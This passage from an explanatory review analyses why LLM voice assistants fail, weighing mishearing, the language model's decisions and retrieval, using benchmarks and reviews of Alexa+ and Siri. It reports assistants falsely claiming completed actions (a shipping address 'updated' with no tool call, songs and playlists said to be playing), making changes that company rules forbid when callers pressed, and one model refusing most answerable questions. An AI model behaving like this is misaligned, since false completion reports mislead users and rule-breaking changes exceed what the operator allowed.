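A text-based assistant completed all 200 tasks. The voice assistants completed between 14% and 41% of them in all three test conditions (ordinary, noisy, and with interruptions). At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-Realtime-2 got 69% of values wrong on the first attempt, against 65% for Gemini and 42% for Grok. More reasoning did not reliably help. Moving GPT-Realtime-2 from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest raised its success rate across the three conditions from 15% to 20% with ordinary instructions but lowered it from 45.5% to 38.5% with detailed ones.

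Two people reviewed 90 of the failed calls and attributed 81 of the failures to the assistant. They classed 42 of these as transcription errors and 16 as logic errors, and could not agree on the type of another 15. Mishearing was the most common cause in this test, even for models released in 2026.

GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini checked about two-thirds of the values they had got wrong, and Grok checked 94%, but only 24% to 37% of the errors they checked were corrected. Some assistants kept the wrong value or made up a new one. When Ray and Barres explicitly instructed the assistants to ask for a spelling, read the value back, correct it and get a confirmation, success across the three conditions rose to between 37% and 54%, but each call took 21 to 28 seconds longer.

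These figures overstate how often mishearing would make ordinary requests fail. Half the values were deliberately difficult, and a call failed if a single character was wrong. Success across the three conditions ranged from 60% for dates to 2% for medicine names. A request to play some jazz contains no value as easy to get wrong as a medicine name.

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven cascades, each combining a recogniser, an LLM and speech synthesis, on simulated calls to an airline, a healthcare personnel department and an IT help desk. Cascades that transcribed names, dates and codes more accurately tended to complete more tasks (a correlation of 0.93). However, the sample is small, and developers who choose a good recogniser may also choose a good LLM. A better test changes only the sound. When *EVA-Bench* gave the callers a French accent, the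 cascades' task completion fell by 10 percentage points on average, and with both the accent and coffee-shop noise it fell by 19 points.

Nearly all of this speech was synthetic, as in the Korean study, and a synthetic voice may be clearer than a real caller's or may lack cues that a real one provides. Recognisers also lose exact values in real recordings. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test with 300 workplace recordings by human speakers. Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet both had a WER of about 10%, but Whisper preserved 87% of the 1,482 marked values, such as phone numbers and file paths, while Parakeet preserved 79%. An assistant using Parakeet would therefore receive about one in five of these values wrong, and comparing WERs would not reveal that Whisper was the better choice.

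### Failures with nothing misheard

Mishearing does not explain some of SpeechGym's failures. When a caller insisted, the assistant sometimes made a change that the company's rules did not allow, then ended the call as though it had helped. It had understood the request and should have refused it. On *τ-Voice*, the untrained model made unauthorised changes in 23% of tasks, and training cut this to 10%. Fan and colleagues suggest that an emotional voice puts more pressure on the model than the same words in writing, but they did not measure how often it gave in during text runs.

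The effect of mishearing also depends on the task. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* examined cases where the speech model Ultravox and its matching cascade both gave wrong answers. In sorting news stories by topic, 81% of these shared errors occurred despite a correct transcript. In judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, 66% involved a damaged transcript, since losing a single "not" can reverse the answer. *PARSA-Bench* (2026), a test of models on Persian audio, also found that answers that depended on the content of the speech got steadily worse as transcription did, while transcription quality had little effect on multiple-choice reasoning.

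Bogavelli and colleagues tested two cascades with the same recogniser, Deepgram's Nova-3, but different LLMs. The one with GPT-5.4 completed 61% of tasks, and the one with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini completed 46%. Their speech synthesis also differed, but that is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap in how often the database ended up correct. On the complete tasks of *τ-Voice*, the best score rose from 30% to 67% between August 2025 and April 2026. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports in *τ-voice* that the largest jump came from a speech model with explicit reasoning.

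## The case that the language model's decisions are the main cause

On the rival view, most failures come from what the LLM does after the assistant has heard the request correctly. In one call, the LLM may have to check who the caller is, apply the company's rules, find the right record, choose a tool, wait for the caller's consent and report the result. It can make a mistake at any of these points, even with a perfect transcript. In the Dr Patel example, it could choose the cardiologist's appointment without asking, or say "Done" after the calendar had rejected the change.

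On this view, when a speech recognition error leads to a failed task, the LLM's failure to recover from the error is part of the cause. If the LLM's decisions are the main cause of failures, assistants should often fail even when the audio is clear, and better reasoning should prevent many failures without any change to the audio.

### The same tasks by text and by voice

The customer-service benchmark *τ-Voice*, which researchers at Sierra and Princeton University published in March 2026, tests the first of these predictions. Its 278 tasks cover a shop (114), an airline (50) and a telephone company (114). A simulated caller might want to return one item and exchange another, or change a flight under the airline's fare rules. To pass, the assistant must leave the database in the correct final state and give the caller any information the task requires.

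The researchers tested speech-to-speech models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on clean and realistic calls. The clean calls had American accents and telephone-quality sound, with no background noise or interruptions. The realistic calls added other accents, street noise, gaps in the sound, coughs, interruptions and remarks to someone else in the room. Two OpenAI models did the same tasks in text.

| System | Text | Clean audio | Realistic audio |
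|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (with reasoning) | 85% | | |
| GPT-4.1 (without reasoning) | 54% | | |
| xAI voice model | | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI voice model | | 49% | 35% |
| Google voice model | | 31% | 26% |

Even with clean audio, which removes much of the difficulty of recognizing speech, the best voice model failed about half the tasks and scored 34 points below GPT-5. Noise, accents and interruptions lowered each voice model's score by another 5 to 14 points. If GPT-5 is the right text baseline, most of the gap between text and voice was already present with clean audio.

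### What went wrong in the failed calls

Two people then examined 91 failed calls and labelled the first critical error in each. They agreed on 84% of the calls and settled the rest by discussion. The calls came from two groups of tasks. In one, GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5.2 both succeeded in text, but most of the voice models failed in clean audio. In the other, most of the voice models succeeded in clean audio but failed in realistic audio.

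| First critical error | Tasks that failed in clean audio | Tasks that failed only in realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
| Logical error | 13 | 16 |
| Transcription error | 10 | 16 |
| Hallucination | 6 | 6 |
| Missed speech or stopped responding | 1 | 4 |
| Ran out of time | 4 | 1 |
| Error by the simulated caller | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 43 | 48 |

A hallucination here is something the assistant made up, such as an item number or a change to an order. Logical errors and hallucinations account for 41 of the 91 failures, compared with 26 for transcription errors. The gap is largest in clean audio, with 19 failures compared with 10, on tasks that two text models had shown an LLM could do.

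The paper's headline figure, that 79% to 90% of failures came from "agent behavior", is weaker evidence for blaming the language model's decisions than it sounds. "Agent behavior" covers all errors made by the assistant rather than the simulated caller, including mishearing a name.

The logical category is also broad. It covers wrong tool arguments, actions on the wrong item, and failures to follow the instruction to ask for a spelling. Some logical errors may therefore have occurred in calls where the assistant also had trouble recognizing speech.

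In both groups, the main bottleneck was authentication, the step in which the assistant confirms who is calling. Assistants got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter, and without the right account they could do nothing else. Sierra writes that once this happens, "everything downstream fails". This supports mishearing as the main cause, even though the same benchmark found more logical errors. QCon AI's *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk on *τ-Voice*, instead attributes failures to small distortions that build up into errors in tool calls, and says a single bad transcription is rarely the cause.

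### A caller who hung up satisfied

In one published call, the assistant fails even though it correctly hears every detail it needs. The simulated customer, calling from a noisy street, wants to exchange a 1,000-piece jigsaw for the easiest one available and to correct her address in her profile and on two orders.

Google's Gemini Live first searches for pat.doe@example.com, an email address the user never gave, and finds no account. It then asks for her name and postcode, recognizes both correctly and finds her account. It also recognizes her street number, 445, correctly and updates her profile.

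When she asks the assistant to use the new address for all her orders, it offers to change one of them. She agrees, and it tells her that it has updated the shipping address, although it has made no tool call. It has not exchanged the jigsaw either. She had said "Yes, please" to a 500-piece puzzle, but the assistant stayed silent for five seconds and she moved on to her address. She thanks it and hangs up after three minutes, with one of the four required changes made.

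The lost exchange may be partly a turn-taking problem, but another of the labelled failures was plainly a false report of completion. The assistant told the caller "I've updated your shipping address" without calling any tool. Perfect speech recognition would not have prevented either failure.

### What more reasoning changes

Voice models have improved greatly since March. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* ranked Phonic 1 first on the benchmark at 79.9%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 at 74.5% and Grok Voice 3.0 at 71.6%. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The leaderboard's Chinese edition, *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, identifies the test as τ-Voice 2.0, and no Grok model before 3.0 reaches the 67% that Sierra reported for xAI's best model in April.

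Comparisons within the leaderboard are more useful, because several models appear twice with different amounts of reasoning.

| Voice model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 30.8% | 39.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 38.0% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 26.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-Live-1 | 59.3% | 74.5% |

Every score rises, and Gemini 3.8 Live's failure rate falls from about 70% to 31% with extended thinking on the same kind of calls. Google may have changed more than the thinking between the two versions, but this is the best evidence that poor decisions, and not only mishearing, were causing voice models to fail.

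The GPT-Live-1 result is smaller but easier to interpret, because only the backend changed. The score rose 15 points between a run with OpenAI's Sol at low effort and one with GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, so the gain probably came from better decisions. Each score is from a single trial. Artificial Analysis also gave GPT-Live-1 extra instructions and a different caller setup, which makes comparisons with other companies' models less reliable.

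In the earlier tests of GPT-Realtime-2, more reasoning did not reliably help the model get names, dates and addresses right. There is therefore little sign that reasoning also improves hearing, though it could in principle, for example by prompting the assistant to question an odd name.

On simpler tasks, the advantage of reasoning mostly disappears. Artificial Analysis also asks people to complete the same scenario, such as booking a dental appointment, with two unidentified voice models, and counts how often the final tool calls are correct. Gemini 3.8 Live succeeded in 93.2% of these conversations without extended thinking and 89.1% with it. GPT-Live-1 also did slightly worse with Astra (87.4%) than with Sol (90.9%). The case that the model's decisions are the main cause is therefore strongest for long tasks with many rules, and much weaker for a single booking.

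### The language model without the sound

*MTVA-Bench* (September 2026), by Mishra and colleagues at the voice-agent company Smallest AI, tested LLMs without audio. The LLMs received text in the form that a speech recogniser would produce and handled 490 simulated calls in seven languages. Another LLM played the caller, using a private list of facts and aims. A mock backend imitated the company's software and responded to the arguments that each LLM sent.

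In one scenario, a dairy cooperative's assistant phones a farmer to ask how much milk she will supply that evening. She has none, because a cow has an infection. The assistant has to record this with a tool that returns a confirmation only if it is given the right collection centre, the evening shift and the category "cattle health". If the LLM chooses the right tool but the wrong category, the tool returns "not recorded".

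The researchers deliberately split a caller's turn into several messages in 43 scenarios and garbled words in another 10. In the remaining 437, the LLM received the caller's words intact, so a speech recogniser could not have caused its mistakes.

The test covered seven LLMs. The weakest, PhoneLLM, scored 33.4 out of 100 overall. The other six differed little in how often they chose the right tool, but much more in how well they used it. The scores below are percentages of the available points.

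| Measure | Lowest of the six | Highest of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Right tool | 82.3 | 88.7 |
| Right argument values | 64.9 | 78.1 |
| Result the caller asked for | 42.4 | 73.3 |
| Whole task | 62.4 | 73.6 |
| Conversation | 36.3 | 74.1 |
| Overall | 49.5 | 73.9 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash chose the right tool most often but finished third overall. If the test had scored only tool names, the spread among the six models would have been 6.4 points instead of 24.4. Mishra and colleagues attribute most of the difference to wrong argument values, actions in the wrong order, broken rules, and what the LLMs told callers before and after using a tool.

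However, more than three-quarters of the 24.4-point spread comes from how the models handled the conversation rather than from failed tasks. The overall score gives equal weight to the task and the conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol, in first place, led Qwen3.8-27B, in sixth, by 10.8 points on the task and 37.8 on the conversation.

Some of those conversational faults would annoy a caller without changing the outcome. GPT-5.2 made 2,672 of its 2,765 tool calls without saying anything to the caller, so the line went quiet. In 43 of 60 Hindi conversations, Qwen3.8-27B wrote mostly in the Latin alphabet, which a Hindi speech synthesiser cannot read properly.

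The absolute scores support the view better than the spread does. Even the best of the seven models missed more than a quarter of the points for achieving what the caller wanted, although there were almost no recognition errors. Code, not another LLM, checked the tool calls for the right tool, arguments and order, and the six stronger models earned only 59% to 71% of the points on that check.

Two choices by Mishra and colleagues may have made the LLMs look worse than they would in a well-designed product. They turned off reasoning wherever they could, although the *τ-Voice* results suggest that reasoning matters a lot for difficult tasks, and they ran each scenario only once per model. The scoring may also have hidden failures. Another LLM, Claude Opus 5, judged whether the models had followed the rules and flagged between 162 and 1,051 further violations per model that did not count towards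 the score. The researchers checked 12 of these and found all of them genuine, including a claim to have saved a record when no tool had confirmed it. Twelve is too few to estimate how many of the other flags were right.

The test shows that an assistant built on one of these LLMs would still fail often if its speech recogniser were perfect. Because the test has no sound, it cannot show that the LLM's decisions cause more failures than mishearing does.

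### Alexa+ and Siri in use

Amazon's Alexa+ and Apple's new Siri have brought LLMs into voice assistants that people already used for music, messages and calendars. In *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment* (August 2026), David Pogue describes giving Alexa+ 135 tasks, many from Amazon's own list of things to try. Alexa+ got about half right.

One of the failures was clearly a mishearing. Alexa+ asked how soon Pogue needed a plumber and displayed four possible answers. When he chose "ASAP", it replied, "I'm Alexa, not Shaq." Even here, better use of the context would have helped, since only four answers made sense.

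In most of the failures that one Alexa+ user describes at length, the assistant seems to have heard him correctly. When he asked for a takeaway through Grubhub, it repeatedly asked him to choose between Grubhub and Uber Eats, even after saying it would use Grubhub. It also gave the price of a laptop as $639 while its screen showed $696.

The clearest false reports came when Pogue asked for music. He requested "Take Five" by Dave Brubeck and got a different recording. When he complained, Alexa+ said the real "Take Five" was now playing, but played another wrong track. On the next attempt it played nothing for 23 seconds, then said, "The song should be playing now." Pogue eventually worked out that Alexa+ had his Spotify account listed as a free one, which does not allow requests for individual songs. After he reconnected the account, the requests worked.

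This failure had at least two causes. A wrong account setting, not a mishearing or a bad decision by the LLM, stopped the song from playing. The assistant then reported success, which hid the problem, and Pogue spent hours looking for a fault that an accurate reply could have explained. When he asked for a playlist of Broadway opening numbers, Alexa+ again reported success falsely. It claimed to have created the playlist and played the finale of *Company*, although the feature works only with Amazon Music and he was using Spotify.

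The older software behind Alexa may explain some of these problems. Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon had designed it to fetch prepared replies rather than generate new ones, and that some Alexa devices stopped working in internal tests of the switch to AI. An outside reviewer cannot see which part of the system produced a false sentence, so attributing the sentence to the LLM's decision is an inference from its wording.

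Pogue's results also don't give a failure rate for ordinary use, because he is one person with one set of accounts and he deliberately tried a wide range of features. Calendar requests, including one to move a board meeting from Tuesday to Friday at 3 p.m., worked flawlessly. Amazon told him that his experience was atypical and that it had begun to fix several of the bugs. A reviewer for Consumer Reports was more positive, calling Alexa+ "a much better assistant" than the old Alexa but still "far from perfect".

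Reports on Siri give this view less support. Persaud (2026), in *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, describes Siri finding her holiday dates in her email and then finding a friend's message about the airport transfer. She complains that Siri sometimes goes silent after a request and that her iPhone answers when she is talking to her watch. These failures are easy to notice, and they may occur before an LLM has made any decision about the request.

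Companies' own figures don't settle the matter either. SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, estimates that Grok Voice resolves about 70% of Starlink customer calls without human help, according to a SiliconANGLE article on Grok Voice 3.0 (Riley, 2026). This figure alone cannot show how many calls ended with the right result, because a caller who wrongly believes the assistant has changed her address has no reason to ask for a human.

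### Separating the model from the channel

The main weakness of the March *τ-Voice* comparison is that it changes both the model and the type of input. GPT-5 works from text and reasons at length, while the voice models work from sound. Some of the 34-point gap may therefore come from weaker models rather than from the use of speech. The gap in clean audio is only 3 points against GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering.

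The overall figures also don't show how widely results differ between the three kinds of task. For each kind, the table lists the voice model that did best in clean audio, with its scores in clean and realistic audio.

| Tasks | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | Best voice model, clean | Same model, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 81% | 76% | 71% (OpenAI) | 45% |
| Airline | 83% | 53% | 48% (OpenAI) | 40% |
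| Telecoms | 90% | 34% | 58% (xAI) | 40% |

On telecom calls, GPT-4.1 scored 24 points lower than a voice model, even though GPT-4.1 was given the text and the voice model worked from audio. Most of the difficulty in these calls therefore seems to lie in working out what to do. On retail calls, which are full of names, email addresses and order numbers, GPT-4.1 did nearly as well as GPT-5. The conditions of the call mattered more in retail, since realistic audio cut the score of OpenAI's voice model from 71% to 45%.

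Mishearing explains only part of this drop. When the researchers added one difficulty at a time to the retail calls, OpenAI's model lost 4 points with background noise, 11 with accents, and 14 with interruptions and other turn-taking problems. Accents alone lowered xAI's score by 18 points but Google's by only 1. The accents came from synthetic voices, so the accent figures are a rough guide to how the models would handle real speakers.

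SpeechGym avoided this problem by using the same model for text and speech, and found that speech mainly added misheard values. This is better evidence of what speech adds than *τ-Voice* provides, but it comes from one fairly small model. The two results are compatible because speech can add mainly hearing errors to a given model while differences in reasoning explain why some voice models complete twice as many tasks as others on the same calls.

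Sierra acknowledges in *τ-voice* that it has not yet published a comparison between cascades and speech-to-speech models, which it considers the cleanest way to separate the effects of speech and model design. Sierra and Smallest AI both sell voice agents, so they have a commercial interest in how customers explain failed calls. Sierra has made its tasks and code public, and Artificial Analysis, which does not sell voice agents, runs its own tests with them. No outside group has checked the *MTVA-Bench* results this way, and Mishra and colleagues mark their runs as unofficial.

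## The case that retrieval enlarges small errors

A third view holds that the harm an error causes depends less on where it starts than on how later stages handle it. A misheard name does no harm if retrieval still finds the right record, but it can make the answer wrong if retrieval returns a convincing passage about someone else. This view focuses mainly on retrieval because it can turn one wrong word into several paragraphs of wrong evidence, which the LLM then uses to answer. If this view is right, the same transcripts should cause more wrong answers with some retrieval systems than with others, and retrieval should also cause wrong answers when the transcript is perfect.

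### Where a wrong name enters the search

The simplest current method is similarity search. Software cuts the documents into passages, and an embedding model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for passages of similar meaning. The system converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest lists and gives them to the LLM. It never looks up the name directly. A wrong name changes the question's numbers and leaves the other words with more influence, so the search may find passages on the right subject but about the wrong person.

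Some questions need facts from several documents. To say which of two films had the older director, a system must find who directed each film and when each director was born. Graph search prepares for such questions in advance. In HippoRAG2, for example, an LLM reads the whole collection and extracts facts that link people, places and works, such as a film and its director. When a question arrives, the system matches the names in it to entities in this graph and spreads a score outward along the links, so that closely connected entities score highest. It combines these scores with a similarity search over the extracted facts to choose its passages. If a name in the question is wrong, the graph search starts from the wrong entity or has no starting point.

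Repeated search can use either method. The LLM reads the first passages, writes a sentence of reasoning and a new query, and searches again. The misheard name is in the first query, and the LLM may copy it into the later ones. The LLM can also recover the right name if one of the passages contains it.

### One set of transcripts in four search systems

*Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (Bao, 2026) compared these methods on the same spoken questions. The test used 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Microsoft's speech software read every question aloud in four voices, with US, Indian, Filipino and Nigerian accents, and Whisper large-v3 transcribed the recordings. The transcripts went to similarity search and to HippoRAG2, each with and without up to three rounds of repeated search. GPT-4o mini wrote all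 the answers. Each system also answered the original written questions, so comparing the two sets of results shows the effect of transcription errors.

Bao scored the answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. Precision (P) is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer:

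F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference is "Hanuman Patal Vijay" and the system answers "Vijay", precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5. The scores below are averages over the HotpotQA questions. Whisper's WER was 9.4% for the US voice and 14.5% for the Nigerian voice, the highest of the four voices.

| Search system | Written question | US voice | Nigerian voice | Loss, written to Nigerian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
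| Similarity search | 0.617 | 0.574 | 0.513 | 0.104 |
| Similarity search, repeated | 0.638 | 0.594 | 0.523 | 0.115 |
| Graph search | 0.711 | 0.670 | 0.595 | 0.116 |
| Graph search, repeated | 0.730 | 0.688 | 0.588 | 0.142 |

Given the same transcripts, the most elaborate system lost 37% more performance than the simplest one in one collection, and 42% and 67% more in the other two. Bao concludes that the added components amplify recognition errors.

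With the Nigerian voice, the elaborate system still scored higher than simple search, at 0.588 against 0.513, because its lead on written questions was so large. That lead probably comes largely from questions that require it to link one entity to another, and a wrong name prevents this. Simple search gets many of the same questions wrong even with perfect text, so wrong names lower its score less.

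For this reason, the size of the loss exaggerates the amplification. Dividing each loss by the system's score on written questions gives a fairer comparison:

| Share of F1 lost with the Nigerian voice | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 17% | 29% | 15% |
| Similarity search, repeated | 18% | 34% | 21% |
| Graph search | 16% | 28% | 19% |
| Graph search, repeated | 19% | 30% | 19% |

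By this measure, the most elaborate system lost only one to four percentage points more than the simplest. Graph search on its own lost a slightly smaller share than similarity search in two of the three collections, so there is little evidence here that it makes errors worse.

The evidence against repeated search is better. Repeated search raised the share lost in five of the six comparisons. On HotpotQA, it lowered graph search's score with the Nigerian voice from 0.595 to 0.588, even though it had raised the score on written questions. For similarity search, one extra round reduced the loss from 0.104 to 0.096, probably because the first passages sometimes supplied the correct name, but by the third round the loss had risen to 0.115.

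### "Honourable Peter Vijay"

One question was whether the director of *Hanuman Patal Vijay* or the director of *Young and Dangerous: The Prequel* was born earlier. All four systems correctly answered *Hanuman Patal Vijay* when the question was written. With the Nigerian voice, Whisper transcribed that title as "Honourable Peter Vijay".

Similarity search could then match little except the other film's title and some general words about films and directors. GPT-4o mini chose the other film and scored zero. Graph search did better because "Vijay" still led it to the right part of the graph, and the answer "Vijay" earned an F1 of 0.5. But when the LLM could search repeatedly, it wrote its next query about "Honourable Peter Vijay", lost the useful clue and answered incorrectly. A later stage therefore undid a partial recovery, as the third view predicts.

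The US voice produced a much smaller error, "Hanuman Patil Vijay". Both systems without repeated search still scored 1, but both with it fell to 0.67. Bao describes them as broken by a single letter, which is probably too harsh. An answer of "Hanuman Patil Vijay" would score 0.67, since two of its three words match the reference. If that was the answer, the systems chose the right film and repeated the misspelling, which a listener would hardly notice.

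### Wrong names and two attempts to fix them

Bao compared transcripts with the original questions in cases where a system answered the written question correctly but the spoken one incorrectly. Whisper had changed or dropped a name in most of these cases: 87% to 96% in 2WikiMultiHopQA, 67% to 82% in HotpotQA and 54% to 78% in MuSiQue, depending on the system and the accent.

These shares are less conclusive than they look. A simple program did the labelling and treated any capitalised word as a name. Whisper also altered 44% of all the names spoken by the Nigerian voice in 2WikiMultiHopQA. Questions in that dataset usually contain several names, so many of the questions that the systems still answered correctly must also have contained a wrong one.

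Bao then tried two lightweight repairs on the condition with the largest losses, the Nigerian voice in 2WikiMultiHopQA. In the first, Whisper transcribed each recording five times with different amounts of randomness, and the system searched with every distinct transcript. The results ranged from a 2.2% increase in the loss to a 2.5% reduction. The second repair replaced each name in the transcript with a similar-sounding one from the document collection, and reduced the loss by between 4.4% and 11.1%.

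He takes the poor results as a sign that the search systems amplify the remaining errors, but the results fit the mishearing view at least as well. If all five transcripts contain a wrong name, the recogniser has lost the information before any search begins, and "Honourable Peter" may sound too different from "Hanuman Patal" for a sound-based match to connect them.

Results with a different recogniser further support the third view. SeamlessM4T transcribed the same recordings with a WER of 28.0%, compared with Whisper's 17.1%, yet no system's F1 changed by more than 0.019. The extra errors apparently fell mostly on words that the searches did not need.

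### How much of the shortfall comes from speech

Simple search scored 0.617 on HotpotQA with perfect text, 0.383 below a perfect score. With the Nigerian voice, the shortfall grew to 0.487. Transcription errors therefore account for 0.104 of that shortfall, or about a fifth, compared with about a tenth for the US voice. Even in the most elaborate system, they account for only about a third of the shortfall with the Nigerian voice.

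The remaining shortfall could come from missing passages, poor reasoning by GPT-4o mini or the scoring itself. For example, the answer "The film is Hanuman Patal Vijay" is correct, but its extra words reduce its F1 to 0.75, even though the scoring ignores "the". An average of 0.617 can therefore include many good answers with partial scores, so the shortfall is not a failure rate.

Bao also counted an answer as correct if its F1 was at least 0.5. By that rule, 136 of the 1,000 HotpotQA answers went from right to wrong with the Nigerian voice under simple search, and 177 did under repeated graph search. Average F1 can fall by less than these counts suggest because other answers improve or keep part of their score, so a loss of 0.104 does not mean that 10.4% of answers went wrong. "I don't know" and a confident wrong answer both score zero, so F1 cannot show how many of these failures were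 silent.

### What synthetic voices and a small model leave open

Bao used one synthetic voice for each accent, so the results cannot separate the effect of the accent from that of the voice. He also compared the transcription errors with those from 500 recordings of real Nigerian speech. Whisper's WER was higher on the real speech (28.9%) and it altered a similar share of names (41%), which suggests that the synthetic voice did not exaggerate the problem. The recordings were of general speech, so they tested the recogniser but not the searches.

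GPT-4o mini is a bigger limitation, because this small model also extracted the facts for the graph and wrote the follow-up queries. When a search finds no film called "Honourable Peter Vijay", a stronger model might try a similar title or ask the user. Repeated search does harm largely because the LLM decides to keep using a doubtful name, so this part of Bao's evidence also supports the view that the model's decisions are to blame.

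### When better search absorbs the errors

Better retrieval does not always make a voice assistant more fragile. In *SQuTR*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used software to read 37,317 English and Chinese search queries aloud in 200 voices, then measured how well 12 retrieval models ranked the relevant documents. Their main score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results. The table shows results for the English queries without background noise. Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the query, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a large model for similarity search.

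| Input | WER | Keyword search | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written query | none | 0.391 | 0.669 |
| Transcript from Whisper large-v3 | 3.3% | 0.359 | 0.645 |
| Transcript from Whisper Tiny | 10.3% | 0.297 | 0.586 |

The weakest recogniser with the better search method easily beat the best recogniser with keyword search. Replacing the search method added about 0.29 to the score, compared with about 0.06 for replacing the recogniser. This supports the claim that later stages largely determine how well the system works.

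The results also contradict the idea that errors hurt better search methods more. Replacing written queries with Whisper large-v3's transcripts lowered keyword search's score by 8% and Qwen3-Embedding-8B's by only 4%. When the noise was as loud as the speech, the losses were 14% and 8%. A misspelled name may match no document in a keyword search, whereas an embedding model can still use the rest of the query.

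The two studies are compatible because Li and colleagues tested only systems that search once, while Bao's clearest losses came from repeated searches. Li and colleagues also scored the ranking of documents rather than the final answer, so their test would not detect an LLM that misused good results. The one retriever they tested that searches directly from sound did worse than the best cascades.

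### When the passages do not contain the answer

Even with a perfect transcript, the search may not find the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a set of passages sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer to the question. They estimate that the passages supplied with MuSiQue questions were insufficient 55.4% of the time, which may help explain why Bao's systems did so poorly on that dataset even with written questions.

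Retrieved passages also made LLMs more likely to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of the extra answers were right, and refusing whenever the passages are insufficient would lose them. The models Joren and colleagues tested correctly answered between 35% and 62% of questions with insufficient passages, partly by using information learned in training.

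An instruction can prevent much of the guessing. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested models on three-part questions with material that often covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. With an added sentence telling them to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover something, the rates fell to 0% and 6%.

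The remaining errors were harder to spot. A model given a statement that many job sites prohibit bots might answer a question about using one with an unqualified "No". In the instructed answers, the stronger of two LLM judges found unsupported additions like this in 17% of the covered parts for Claude and 19% for Llama. The test had only 30 cases, all by one author. The problem could be worse in speech, where developers want short replies and qualifications are the easiest thing to cut.

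The same kind of instruction is much less effective when a passage is wrong. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models the same questions with different passages and told them to decline if the information was insufficient. When the passages were on the right subject but lacked the answer, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. When Setiawan replaced the correct answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one, such as a different singer's name, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those responses repeated the planted answer.

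A misheard name can have a similar effect, because the search may return a fluent passage that answers a question about someone else. The passages did contain an answer, which is what the models checked for.

Setiawan also had the models answer from memory and decline to reply if that answer was confident and disagreed with the passage. This cut replies to questions with misleading passages to 13.3%, but it also cut replies to questions with good passages from 79.3% to 33.4%. This check would also help little with a user's own calendar, which no model has memorised.

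His models had at most 8 billion parameters, but larger ones had trouble with flawed passages too. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on passages with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. In cases that called for refusal, the best model refused for the right reason 73.0% of the time when given a single document, and the best result with several documents was 47.4%. Neither larger size nor longer reasoning consistently improved the results. These scores understate how often the models noticed a problem, because a refusal for the wrong reason counted as a failure. GPT-4o rarely missed a case that called for refusal, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered.

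### Outdated passages and the wrong person

A passage can also be genuine and about the right subject but out of date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 questions in medicine, law, software and platform policy whose official answers had changed. They then added one outdated document to each question that a model had answered correctly without retrieval. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

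The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When the prompt only presented the outdated document, a Llama model changed 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%. Adding an instruction to follow the document raised the figures to 66% and 75%. This creates a problem for developers, because telling a model to rely on the supplied material also stopped the guessing in Mohammadi's test.

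Putting dates on the documents helped only a little. But when the prompt included the date the old advice stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases, and the largest Llama model in at least 47. A developer can prevent many of these errors by storing an expiry date with each record. Search alone will not filter out outdated passages, which the retrievers in *HoH* (2025) returned more than half the time.

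The wrong Dr Patel is a different problem, because both records are current and the name is correct. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Amin (2026) tested three ways of searching 167,050 filings by US companies, with 20 questions and three attempts at each. On questions that a single document could answer, similarity search succeeded in only 3 of 15 attempts, while graph search succeeded in all 15. Descriptions of supply-chain risks, for instance, look much alike whichever company wrote them, and similarity search had no way to restrict its results to one company.

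In the same test, an LLM that wrote database queries produced six confident false statements, each time by merging different people who shared a surname. Graph search made no such error, because it identified each person by the regulator's identification number instead of by name. The test was small and used one LLM, but it shows that a graph can prevent some errors as well as spread others. Fixed identifiers would keep the dentist's and the cardiologist's records apart, but the assistant would still have to work out which Dr Patel the user meant, and a misheard name could still lead it to the wrong identifier.

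Conflicting passages call for different responses depending on the cause of the conflict. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) separates ambiguous questions, which can have several valid answers, from misinformation, which a system should discard. If there are records for two Dr Patels, the assistant should ask the user which one they mean instead of discarding one. The risk of not asking depends on what the assistant does next. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) rates opening the wrong record as low risk, editing it as high risk, and cancelling or deleting it as critical.

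## Which errors change what the assistant does, and how they spread

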